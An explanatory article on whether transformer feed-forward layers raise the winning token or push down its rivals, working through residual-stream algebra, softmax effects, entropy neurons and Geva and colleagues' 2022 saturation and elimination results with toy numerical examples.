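# Do transformer feed-forward layers promote tokens or eliminate competitors?

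## How a feed-forward layer changes the next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token is to come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given "She poured herself a cup of", GPT-2, a much-studied model from 2019, assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

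Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then the feed-forward layer (or MLP layer, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yet most research before *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) had focused on attention.

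A feed-forward layer can make "tea" the most likely next token by raising its score, or by lowering the scores of "coffee" and any other tokens ranked above it. The prediction may be the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes some algebra, most of it simple.

### The residual stream, logits and the softmax

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers. Each attention layer and feed-forward layer then computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Because layers can only add to this total, a layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative.

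So a feed-forward layer that receives the vector x changes it like this:

x → x + FFN(x)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row e_w with x (multiply the two lists number by number, then add up) is that token's raw score, its logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

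p(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable.

The stream is a sum, and matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so each logit is also a sum, with a separate term for every component that wrote to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives one term for each attention head (a unit of the attention part), one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original token vector, and the feed-forward terms can be split further.

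### Splitting the layer's output into sub-updates

A feed-forward layer consists of neurons, and the 12-layer GPT-2 has 3,072 of them in each layer. Neuron i has a vector of input weights, k_i, and a vector of output weights, v_i, called its value vector. Both vectors have the same dimension as the residual stream and do not change with the input text.

1. For each neuron, take the dot product x·k_i. It is large when x points in much the same direction as k_i, so the input weights act as a pattern detector.
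2. Pass the result through a fixed curve f, the activation function. This gives the neuron's coefficient, m_i = f(x·k_i).
3. Multiply each value vector by its neuron's coefficient and add up the results.

In one line:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f(x·k_i) v_i = Σ_i m_i v_i

Each term m_i v_i is a sub-update. Nothing here is an approximation: textbooks usually write the layer as two matrix multiplications with f in between, and this is the same arithmetic with the matrices unpacked. (Some models also add a constant bias vector, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in its version of the formula. Llama and several other recent families leave it out.)

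Now multiply the updated stream by the unembedding matrix. For a single token w,

e_w·(x + FFN(x)) = e_w·x + Σ_i e_w·(m_i v_i)

The first term is the logit that w would have had if the model had stopped just before this layer. Each neuron then adds e_w·(m_i v_i), which is its sub-update's score for w. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits this score into two factors, e_w·v_i and m_i. The first depends only on the model's parameters, so anyone with the weights can compute it for every token without running the model on any text, then rank the vocabulary from the highest value to the lowest, a method called vocabulary projection. The coefficient m_i changes with the text but is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

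In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers, currently x = (1, 2), and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "coffee" and (−1, −1) for "sand". The layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 has input weights (0, 1) and value vector (1, 0), and neuron 2 has input weights (1, 0) and value vector (0, −1.5). If the activation function f leaves positive numbers unchanged, the coefficients are 2 and 1, so the sub-updates are (2, 0) and (0, −1.5). Adding these to x gives (3, 0.5).

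| Token | Logit before | Neuron 1 adds | Neuron 2 adds | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | +2 | 0 | 3 | 27% | 92% |
| coffee | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 8% |
| sand | −3 | −2 | +1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

"Tea" overtakes "coffee", and either neuron would have been enough. With neuron 1 alone the logits of "tea" and "coffee" would be 3 and 2; with neuron 2 alone, 1 and 0.5. Neuron 1 promotes the winner and neuron 2 eliminates its rival, and someone who saw only the final probabilities could not tell which of them had done the work. (The scores concern logits. Whether a token's probability rises as well depends on what happens to all the other logits, because the softmax divides by their total.)

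### Why the same neuron can raise a token and lower it

In the toy case, neuron 2 lowers "coffee" because its coefficient is positive and its value vector points away from "coffee". If the coefficient were negative, the same neuron would raise "coffee". The activation function determines whether the coefficient can be negative.

Early transformers used ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Coefficients in a ReLU model are never negative, so a neuron that disfavours a token can only lower that token's logit or leave it unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU with the formula z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) notes, this function can take negative values. They are small, never below about −0.17, but Geva and colleagues found sub-updates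 with negative coefficients among the ten largest in a GPT-2 layer, measuring size as the coefficient's absolute value times the length of the value vector.

Newer models mostly use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights instead of one. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several kinds, and the one called SwiGLU has become the most common; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. A SwiGLU neuron's coefficient is

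m_i = SiLU(x·g_i) × (x·u_i)

where g_i are the gate weights, u_i the second set of input weights, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is another smoothed ReLU, also known as Swish. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to pay for the extra weight matrix and still got better predictions than with ReLU. He offered no theory of why, and credited "divine benevolence".

Gating greatly affects the sign of the coefficient. When the gate is strongly positive, the coefficient takes the sign of x·u_i and can be as large in the negative direction as in the positive. When the gate is slightly negative, the coefficient takes the opposite sign and is usually much smaller. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron that works in both directions, number 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B. Its value vector points away from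 the token "when". If "when" is absent from the stream but other time-related tokens are present, the coefficient is negative, which reverses the value vector, so the neuron promotes "when". If the other time-related tokens are absent too, the coefficient is positive and the neuron suppresses "when". Classifying the neuron as a promoter or a suppressor of "when" from its output weights alone would therefore miss one of its two effects.

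There is also direct evidence that the negative side of these curves has more than a negligible effect on predictions. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose inputs to the activation function have a distribution far from a bell curve. They set only the negative inputs of these neurons to zero. Altering 2% of the neurons in each layer this way doubled the perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling the perplexity of Qwen3 8B took 5%. The same treatment of randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. With 1% of the unusual neurons altered, the models became much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. In these models the experiment acts on the gate, so it does not reveal which coefficients were negative or which tokens they raised or lowered.

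### Layer normalisation and the layers still to come

The formulas above leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern transformers apply to the stream before each attention or feed-forward layer and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. (Llama 2 and other recent models skip the subtraction.) Everything except the division is linear or constant, so an analyst can merge it into the neighbouring matrices in advance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that this leaves a single number per position, 1/σ, which multiplies every coordinate. It therefore scales all the scores at a position by the same factor, without changing their signs or order. But σ depends on the whole stream, so a sub-update large enough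 to raise it also shrinks every other component's contribution.

Geva and colleagues left normalisation out of their formulas. To check the effect, they compared the 30 highest-scoring tokens for every value vector in GPT-2 with and without normalisation. The two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, counting shared tokens as a fraction of all tokens on either list, so roughly 23 or 24 of the 30 were the same. Random vectors gave an overlap of about zero. The overlap is high enough to identify a value vector's general subject without normalisation, but it is weaker support for the exact score of a particular token.

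Depth is the more serious complication. The last feed-forward layer writes to the stream just before the unembedding, so its scores translate almost directly into final logits. A sub-update in layer 5 also feeds every later layer, and those layers may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. Projecting it straight to the vocabulary captures only its direct effect. The projection also assumes that early layers represent tokens in the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that projecting whole intermediate states this way fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may drift from one representation to another across layers. Researchers still use the decomposition with these limits in mind. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues,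 2026) uses it to find value vectors tied to political parties in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models, and calls it a first-order approximation.

### From key-value memories to concepts

Reading a feed-forward layer neuron by neuron goes back to a 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues, who proposed that the layer works like a memory. The input weights are keys that match patterns in the text, and the value vectors are what the memory returns. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had noted the formal resemblance a year earlier, but Geva and colleagues went further by examining what the memories held.

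Graduate students looked for patterns in the text that activated 160 neurons sampled from a 16-layer model, later nicknamed WikiLM, that was trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they read the 25 fragments of training text that gave the highest coefficients, and they found at least one pattern for every neuron. Neurons in low layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, and those in higher layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows.

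The value vectors were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues projected each one to the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the word that came next in the fragment that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for guessing. So some neurons in the upper layers map a pattern in the text directly to a likely next word, but this falls far short of showing that most do. A single neuron also doesn't usually determine the layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its value vectors.

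Two years later, Geva and colleagues looked for a common theme among a value vector's top tokens, rather than requiring the vector to predict one specific next word. They sampled ten vectors per layer from WikiLM and from the 12-layer GPT-2, and graduate students marked any pattern that covered at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom".

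| Share of top-30 tokens that fitted a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors with matching mean and spread | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs, not counting stop-word and punctuation concepts | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Themes appeared in all layers, including the low ones where the next-word test had failed. People told to find patterns in 30 words will find some, so the random vectors provide a baseline. In GPT-2, about 11 of 30 tokens fit a theme for the real vectors, compared with about 5 for the random ones. The summed output, shown in the bottom row, is much harder to interpret than its parts, which is the reason for splitting the layer up.

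The annotation does not settle whether feed-forward layers promote tokens or eliminate competitors, because the students saw only the top of each ranking. A value vector that mainly pushed down a coherent group of tokens could have looked like noise to them, and in GPT-2 a negative coefficient reverses the whole ranking. The finding that value vectors favour recognisable concepts describes what the vectors contain, but not how the layer uses them to choose a token.

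In 2020, Geva and colleagues suggested that a feed-forward layer might work by eliminating the model's leading candidate, which lets a runner-up take its place. They had noticed that when a layer changed the leading candidate, the new one was usually a compromise, neither the previous leader nor the token that the layer itself scored highest. The 2022 paper, which favored promotion, described the alternatives in terms of sub-updates. A token can reach the top because sub-updates raise its own logit, lower the logits of its rivals, or do both.

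## When a sub-update raises or lowers a token's probability

Geva and colleagues used the sign of a sub-update's score for a token to distinguish promotion from elimination. They wrote that a positive score increases the token's probability and a negative score decreases it. This is often nearly right, but it can fail for the tokens competing for first place, because the softmax divides by a total over all tokens. The exact condition follows from a few lines of algebra, without experiments.

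### The condition for a gain

Suppose for now that the stream goes straight to the unembedding matrix, with no layer normalisation. Let p_u be the probability of token u before the sub-update, and s_u the score that the sub-update gives it. Adding s_w to the logit of token w multiplies exp(logit of w) by exp(s_w), and the same happens to every term in the sum underneath. Dividing top and bottom by the old sum gives

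new p_w = p_w exp(s_w) / Σ_u p_u exp(s_u)

and taking logarithms,

change in log p_w = s_w − T, where T = log Σ_u p_u exp(s_u)

T is the same for every token and is a kind of average score that gives more weight to likely tokens and to high scores. A token gains probability if its score is above T and loses probability if its score is below T.

Geva and colleagues derived their rule by treating the softmax denominator as a constant. All tokens share the denominator, but the sub-update multiplies it by exp(T), so the rule is exact only when T is zero. Unless all the scores are equal, the token with the highest score always gains probability and the one with the lowest always loses it, whatever the signs of their scores. Tokens with scores in between can gain or lose.

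For example, a model could have a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "cow", and two possible sub-updates, A and B.

| Token | Probability before | Score from A | Probability after A | Score from B | Probability after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 66.5% | +0.5 | 36.6% | −1.5 | 36.6% |
| cat | 24.5% | +2 | 60.4% | 0 | 60.4% |
| cow | 9.0% | 0 | 3.0% | −2 | 3.0% |

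For sub-update A, T = log(0.665 × e^0.5 + 0.245 × e^2 + 0.090 × e^0), which is about 1.10. The score for "dog" is positive, but at 0.5 it is below T, so "dog" loses nearly half its probability and is no longer the most probable token.

T also depends on the text, even when the scores do not. Suppose a sub-update adds 3 to the logits of all animal names and leaves the other logits unchanged. If animal names held 1% of the probability beforehand, T is 0.17, and every other token loses about 16% of its probability. If they held 30%, T is 1.91, and every other token loses 85%. The sign rule is therefore a good approximation when a sub-update favours tokens that were unlikely beforehand, and it is least accurate when a sub-update strongly boosts a token that was already likely.

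A sub-update's effect on a token's probability also depends on the other neurons in the layer. Suppose that one of them lowers "cat" by 4 before the model adds sub-update A. "Cat" is then so improbable that A's score of 2 for it has little effect, and A raises "dog" from 87.6% to 89.9%. A would have lowered "dog" if it had been added first, but a layer adds all its sub-updates at once, so neither order is the true one. Because changes in probability, unlike scores, don't add up across neurons, an analyst who wants to divide such a change among the neurons has to choose a rule.

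### Why a sign needs a reference point

Sub-updates A and B have exactly the same effect on the prediction. B's scores are A's scores minus 2, and subtracting the same number from every logit scales every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. Yet under the sign rule, A is pure promotion because it lowers no logit, and B is pure elimination because it raises none.

An analyst can make a positive raw score negative without changing the neuron, by adding the same vector a to every row of the unembedding matrix. (GPT-2 also uses this matrix to look up its input vectors, so the analyst would change only the copy at the output.) Every logit then changes by the same amount, a·x, so the model's predictions stay the same on every text. But the scores of a sub-update m_i v_i all change by a·(m_i v_i). For a suitable a, that change is −2, so a score of 1 becomes −1. We therefore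 can't tell from the model's behaviour whether a raw score is "really" positive.

Promotion and elimination can be told apart only if the vocabulary has at least three tokens. With two, raising one token's logit by 2 gives the same probabilities as lowering the other's by 2. In the example, either raising "cat" by 2 or lowering "dog" by 2 leaves "cat" 2.7 times as likely as "dog", but "cow" ends up at 3.5% in the first case and 21.2% in the second. Promotion and elimination differ in how the two contenders move relative to the rest of the vocabulary, so anyone who uses the terms has to decide what counts as the rest.

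### What centring fixes

The usual choice is the average token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, subtract the mean from the unembedding matrix before they analyse any neuron, because adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output. For a single sub-update, subtracting the matrix's mean row lowers each token's score by the mean score over the vocabulary. Sub-updates A and B then get the same centred scores: −0.33 for "dog", +1.17 for "cat" and −0.83 for "cow".

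Centring is a convention, because it picks one matrix out of infinitely many that give identical predictions. It is a natural choice because the centred matrix has the smallest sum of squared entries of them all, so weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours it when the model uses the matrix only at the output. Centring also ensures that two versions of a model that differ only by an arbitrary shift give the same scores.

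Even after centring, a token with a positive score can lose probability, because the mean score counts every token equally, whereas T weights tokens by their probability. With scores of 1.2 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "cow", the mean is 1.07, so "dog" has a positive centred score. But T is 1.41, which is above the 1.2 for "dog", so the probability of "dog" falls from 66.5% to 53.8%.

In a real model such as GPT-2, the gap can be larger, because nearly all of the 50,257 tokens have almost no chance of coming next. A sub-update that lowers the scores of thousands of these tokens and leaves the plausible tokens' scores unchanged gives every plausible token a positive centred score but barely changes the prediction. Some rows of the matrix may not correspond to usable tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026),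 which analyses models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, keeps the reserved and padding rows in the matrix but picks its leading candidates only from the tokenizer's own tokens.

Geva and colleagues projected value vectors onto the unembedding matrix without first subtracting its mean row, so the plus and minus signs in their 2022 score table are relative to zero rather than to the average token's score. That average is the dot product of the sub-update with the mean row. This average can be far from zero for one neuron and negligibly different from it for another.

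### Comparing the measures

Researchers have several ways to describe what a sub-update does to a token, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | Changes if a constant is added to all logits? | Adds up across sub-updates? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Yes | Yes | Whether the token gains probability; even the sign depends on an arbitrary zero |
| Centred score | No | Yes | Whether the token gains probability |
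| Change in log probability | No | No | Whether the token's own logit moved or its rivals' did |
| Change in rank | No | No | The size of the change, and its cause |
| Logit difference between two tokens | No | Yes | Which of the two moved |

Changes in probability matter for the model's output, but they don't identify the mechanism. The "dog" in the first example loses 30 percentage points whether one describes the cause as A or as B. The size of the change also depends heavily on the token's starting probability. A token that rises from 0.01% to 0.2% becomes 20 times as likely, but gains only 0.19 percentage points. Measuring the change in log probability avoids this problem.

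Rank is a cruder measure than probability. Geva and colleagues defined their saturation and elimination events by rank, which makes the events easy to find, but a token can fall in rank while its probability rises. If three tokens go from 40%, 35% and 25% to 45%, 50% and 5%, the first would count as having fallen from first place even though it became more likely.

The logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and each sub-update contributes s_a − s_b to it, with no T to subtract. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used a version of this difference to trace how models count letters, comparing the logit of the correct number with the average logit of the two likeliest wrong ones. They chose it for attributing effects to components because probabilities shrink so fast once a token drops out of the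 top few that small changes in logits give a noisy signal. To quantify suppression, they instead used the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct one. That gap shows that the correct answer lost out, but by itself it doesn't show that anything pushed the correct answer down, since raising the wrong answer would widen it too.

Showing elimination in the stricter sense therefore requires at least two measurements. The first compares the rival's score with the scores of tokens outside the contest, to show that the rival itself moved down. The second is the change in probability or in the logit difference, to show that the movement mattered.

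### Changing every logit at once

A sub-update can also affect the prediction without favouring any token, by changing σ, the standard deviation by which the final normalisation divides the stream.

If σ doubles and nothing else changes, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. "Dog" falls from 66.5% to 50.6%, "cat" rises from 24.5% to 30.7% and "cow" from 9.0% to 18.6%. The order stays the same, but the distribution is flatter. Halving σ does the opposite and lifts "dog" to 86.7%. Adjusting the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax, has the same effect. The flattening comes from dividing every logit by the same number, but someone who looked only at probabilities might mistake it for elimination of the leader or promotion of everything else.

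To change the layer-norm scale σ cleanly, a neuron has to write in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Its value vector then lengthens the stream but adds almost nothing to the differences between logits. By Pythagoras, a sub-update at right angles to the (mean-subtracted) stream and r times as long multiplies σ by √(1 + r²), so doubling σ takes a sub-update about 1.7 times as long as the stream. A sub-update can shrink σ only if it partly cancels what is already in the stream.

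GPT-2 has neurons that work this way. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of a 24-layer replication of GPT-2 and called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The neuron's weights were the 15th largest in the model, even though weight decay penalizes large weights. Yet its scores varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. This variation matters because a score that is the same for all tokens, however large, doesn't change their probabilities.

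To test the neuron's function, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its coefficient at increasingly high values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Both σ and the entropy rose dramatically, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer, whose value vector points almost the opposite way (cosine −0.89), lowered both σ and the entropy. The researchers cautioned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value doesn't show that the model uses it that way on ordinary text, and noted that in some cases a higher coefficient lowered the entropy.

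### Later work on entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to split the 12-layer GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. The amplification drops to nearly zero from about the 755th direction on. All six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively to those last dozen or so directions.

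They also measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through σ:

1. Replace the neuron's coefficient with its average over many texts, and record how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changes.
2. Do the same again, but hold σ at its original value.
3. Compare the two changes. Whatever disappears in the second run depended on σ.

Holding σ fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. About 80% of that effect depended on σ in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% did in Pythia and Gemma models, so most of the effect there comes through other mechanisms.

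Stolfo and colleagues also found signs that GPT-2 uses such neurons on ordinary inputs. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model becomes very confident the second time. Holding one entropy neuron down to its average activation from the first occurrence cut the entropy by up to 70% more. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, raising the model's loss a little when a confident prediction is right and lowering it a lot when one is wrong.

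Another test is to remove the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced σ with a fixed number throughout the GPT-2 models and briefly retrained them. Setting each of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average raised the loss in the original 24-layer model but had no effect in the altered one, as expected if these neurons work only through σ. The effect was also weaker than in the original in a control model that had the same retraining but kept its normalisation, so some of the drop may come from retraining. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

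Entropy neurons are not perfectly neutral between tokens. Tidighet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements followed by a prompt to repeat them, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then set the last layer's entropy neurons to their average. In Phi-1.5, 99.5% of the answers that had followed the false statement still followed it, and 99.5% of those that had followed the model's own knowledge still did. The largest shift was among answers that had matched neither, 2.5% of which switched to copying the statement, compared with 0.3% when the researchers averaged random neurons instead. In Llama-3-8B, averaging the entropy neurons switched 6.2% of such answers to copying.

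Tidighet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The effect is small, but it is informative, because rescaling alone could not have produced it in Llama. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which one is largest, and the experiment always took the model's top choice. Some of these neurons' output must therefore reach particular tokens directly. (In GPT-2 the argument is less strict. Its final normalisation adds a learned constant after the division, so a larger σ pulls the prediction towards a fixed baseline rather than towards equal probabilities, and the top token can change.)

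*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The two versions differ in confidence, but their entropy neurons are largely the same and have similar weights, so entropy neurons don't fully explain a model's confidence.

Other neurons reshape the whole distribution by changing the logits themselves. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One of them, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the prediction closer to the tokens' actual frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise favours common tokens too much. Such a neuron doesn't single out one token to promote or one competitor to eliminate,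 and whether it mostly promotes rare tokens or eliminates common ones depends entirely on which logit shift is counted as zero.

Normalisation also makes a score a less reliable measure of a component's effect, because scores are normally computed with σ held fixed, even though removing the component would change it. Baroni and colleagues tested this approximation on the attention heads of the 12-layer GPT-2 by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recomputing the correct token's logit. The approximation was off by 49% of the true effect on average, while the error was zero in the model without normalisation. A single neuron's sub-update is subject to the same error to the extent that it changes σ, and entropy neurons act mainly by changing σ.

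## Scores measured while the model runs: the 2022 case for promotion

Geva and colleagues ran two models on ordinary text to see how feed-forward layers affect the tokens competing to be the top prediction. They recorded the scores that the largest sub-updates gave to tokens as those tokens became the top prediction or lost that position. Their conclusion that promotion dominates rests mainly on this experiment.

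### Tokens that rise and tokens that fall

The models were the 16-layer WikiLM and the 24-layer version of GPT-2, both with 4,096 neurons per layer. The text was a random sample of 2,000 examples from the validation part of WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, which neither model had seen in training. Before and after each feed-forward layer, the researchers projected the residual stream to the vocabulary and ranked the tokens. They looked for two kinds of event:

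- A saturation event is a feed-forward update after which the model's final answer ranks first and stays first through the remaining layers. Leaving out the last layer, there were 1,184 in WikiLM and 1,579 in GPT-2.
- An elimination event is the update, in one forward pass, at which a top-ranked token falls furthest. There were 1,909 in WikiLM and 1,996 in GPT-2.

The same update can be both a saturation event and an elimination event, because the names describe outcomes. In the paper's illustration, an update changes the ranking from "cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear" to "dog, cat, goat, horse, cow, bear". If "dog" then keeps first place to the end, the update is a saturation event for "dog" and also an elimination event for "cow", which fell from first to fifth.

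For each event, the researchers did the following:

1. Rank the layer's sub-updates by size, |m_i| × ‖v_i‖ (coefficient times vector length).
2. Keep the ten largest, the dominant sub-updates.
3. Compute the score that each of the ten gives to the token in question, which is the risen token in a saturation event and the fallen one in an elimination event.
4. Note the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores, and average each of these over all events.

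They repeated this with ten randomly chosen sub-updates from the same layer.

| Model and sub-updates | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, dominant | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, dominant | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| GPT-2, random | saturation | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2, random | elimination | 0.1 | <0.01 | −0.1 |
| WikiLM, dominant | saturation | 1.2 | <0.01 | −0.8 |
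| WikiLM, dominant | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| WikiLM, random | saturation | 0.02 | <0.01 | −0.02 |
| WikiLM, random | elimination | 0.02 | <0.01 | −0.02 |

The argument for promotion depends on the fallen tokens, whose mean score is close to zero in both models, with the highest and lowest scores nearly balancing. The mean should be clearly negative if dominant sub-updates removed a leading token by pushing it down. Risen tokens get higher maximum scores than fallen tokens (8.5 against 4.0 in GPT-2). Geva and colleagues infer that a few strong sub-updates push the new leader above the old one, rather than pushing the old one down.

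The GPT-2 figures fit this account better than the WikiLM ones. In WikiLM the mean score of a risen token is also practically zero, so the contrast is in the extremes, which are 1.2 and −0.8 for risen tokens and 0.5 and −0.5 for fallen ones. Even in GPT-2, the lowest score is lower for risen tokens (−4.9) than for fallen ones (−3.6), so the eventual winner typically rises despite a large sub-update against it.

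### The last layers are different

The table pools all layers. Geva and colleagues also plotted scores layer by layer for the token that ranked first before each feed-forward update, whether or not it kept that rank. The mean score was zero or higher through most of both models. The highest scores peaked at layers 3 to 5 in GPT-2 and 4 to 11 in WikiLM. But the lowest scores became strongly negative in GPT-2's last two layers and WikiLM's last three, where the researchers acknowledge that dominant sub-updates push the top-ranked token down.

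They traced the extreme scores, positive and negative, to a small number of neurons. They sorted each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction, then checked which clusters were active when a sub-update's score for the leading token passed ±10 in GPT-2 or ±5 in WikiLM. A few clusters, holding 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors and 1.1% of WikiLM's, accounted for the extremes. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and promote unlikely tokens, such as rare words. The others are found in all layers and promote common tokens, such as stop words. Both groups were mostly active when the input had at most three tokens or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

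Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors promoting unlikely tokens are "saturation vectors", which pass on a prediction that is already settled without changing the top tokens. A strongly negative score is compatible with this. Suppose a sub-update lowers every likely token by 3 and leaves the rare ones alone. If rare tokens held 0.1% of the probability before, they hold about 2% afterwards. The leader has a score of −3, but it is still first and its odds against each close rival are unchanged. Whether most of the negative scores in the last layers are this harmless is hard to tell, because the paper doesn't give the scores of the leader's rivals. (Gurnee and colleagues later found suppression neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 models, which target narrower sets of tokens.)

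Nearly half of GPT-2's predictions become final in the two layers where the promotion pattern fails. In a separate count over 10,000 examples, the final prediction moved into first place and stayed there at layer 23 in 14.5% of cases and at layer 24 in 34.2%. The table's saturation rows leave out layer 24. In WikiLM, 35% of predictions become final in the last three layers.

### Using dominant sub-updates to stop early

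If dominant sub-updates indicate that a prediction has settled, a program could monitor them and skip the remaining layers. Geva and colleagues built such an early-exit rule for WikiLM, whose predictions settle sooner than GPT-2's. About a quarter of WikiLM's predictions are final by layer 3.

1. Group the value vectors into 200 clusters.
2. For 9,000 examples, record which clusters the ten dominant sub-updates belong to at each layer, and whether the prediction saturated there.
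3. On a new example, compare the ten clusters at the current layer with the stored sets. Stop if they overlap more with the sets from saturation events at this layer than with the sets from later layers at which no saturation occurred.

On the remaining 1,000 examples, stopping early gave the same token as the full model 94.1% of the time and saved 20% of the layers, or 3.2 out of 16. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the residual stream or on the feed-forward output did about as well, with accuracies of 92.9% to 94.4% and savings of 18.8% to 19.4%. Based on the frequency of saturation at each layer, a perfect rule would save about 6.1 layers, roughly twice the 3.2 saved here.

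The result shows that knowing which ten sub-updates are largest helps determine whether a prediction has settled. It is weak evidence about how the prediction settled, because the rule uses only cluster labels and ignores the signs of the scores. The rule could work just as well if the neurons had pushed down rival tokens. One of the classifiers was also 94.4% accurate using only the residual stream from before the feed-forward layer wrote to it. Much of the signal was therefore already there, and the dominant neurons may be responding to a settled prediction rather than settling it.

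Later work also found the signal in the stream as a whole. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended saturation to lower places in the ranking. It found that GPT2-XL, a 48-layer GPT-2, tends to fix its first choice, then its second, then its third. From the stream alone, a simple classifier could identify with 91.4% accuracy which of the first five places the model was still settling, compared with 20% for guessing.

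### Events selected by their outcome

Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights settled its top tokens in order too, though less consistently and only down to fourth place. This makes it harder to read saturation as a learned mechanism, because random weights encode no knowledge of which token should win. Some token still always ends up first, and one can often look back through the layers and find where it took the lead for good.

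This raises a problem for the 2022 table, because its rows contain only tokens that rose or only tokens that fell. For token w to overtake a leader r, the layer's scores must satisfy

s_w − s_r > the leader's previous lead

so a risen token necessarily outscores the token it overtakes. Selection alone guarantees that. It doesn't guarantee a positive score, since lowering the leader would do as well.

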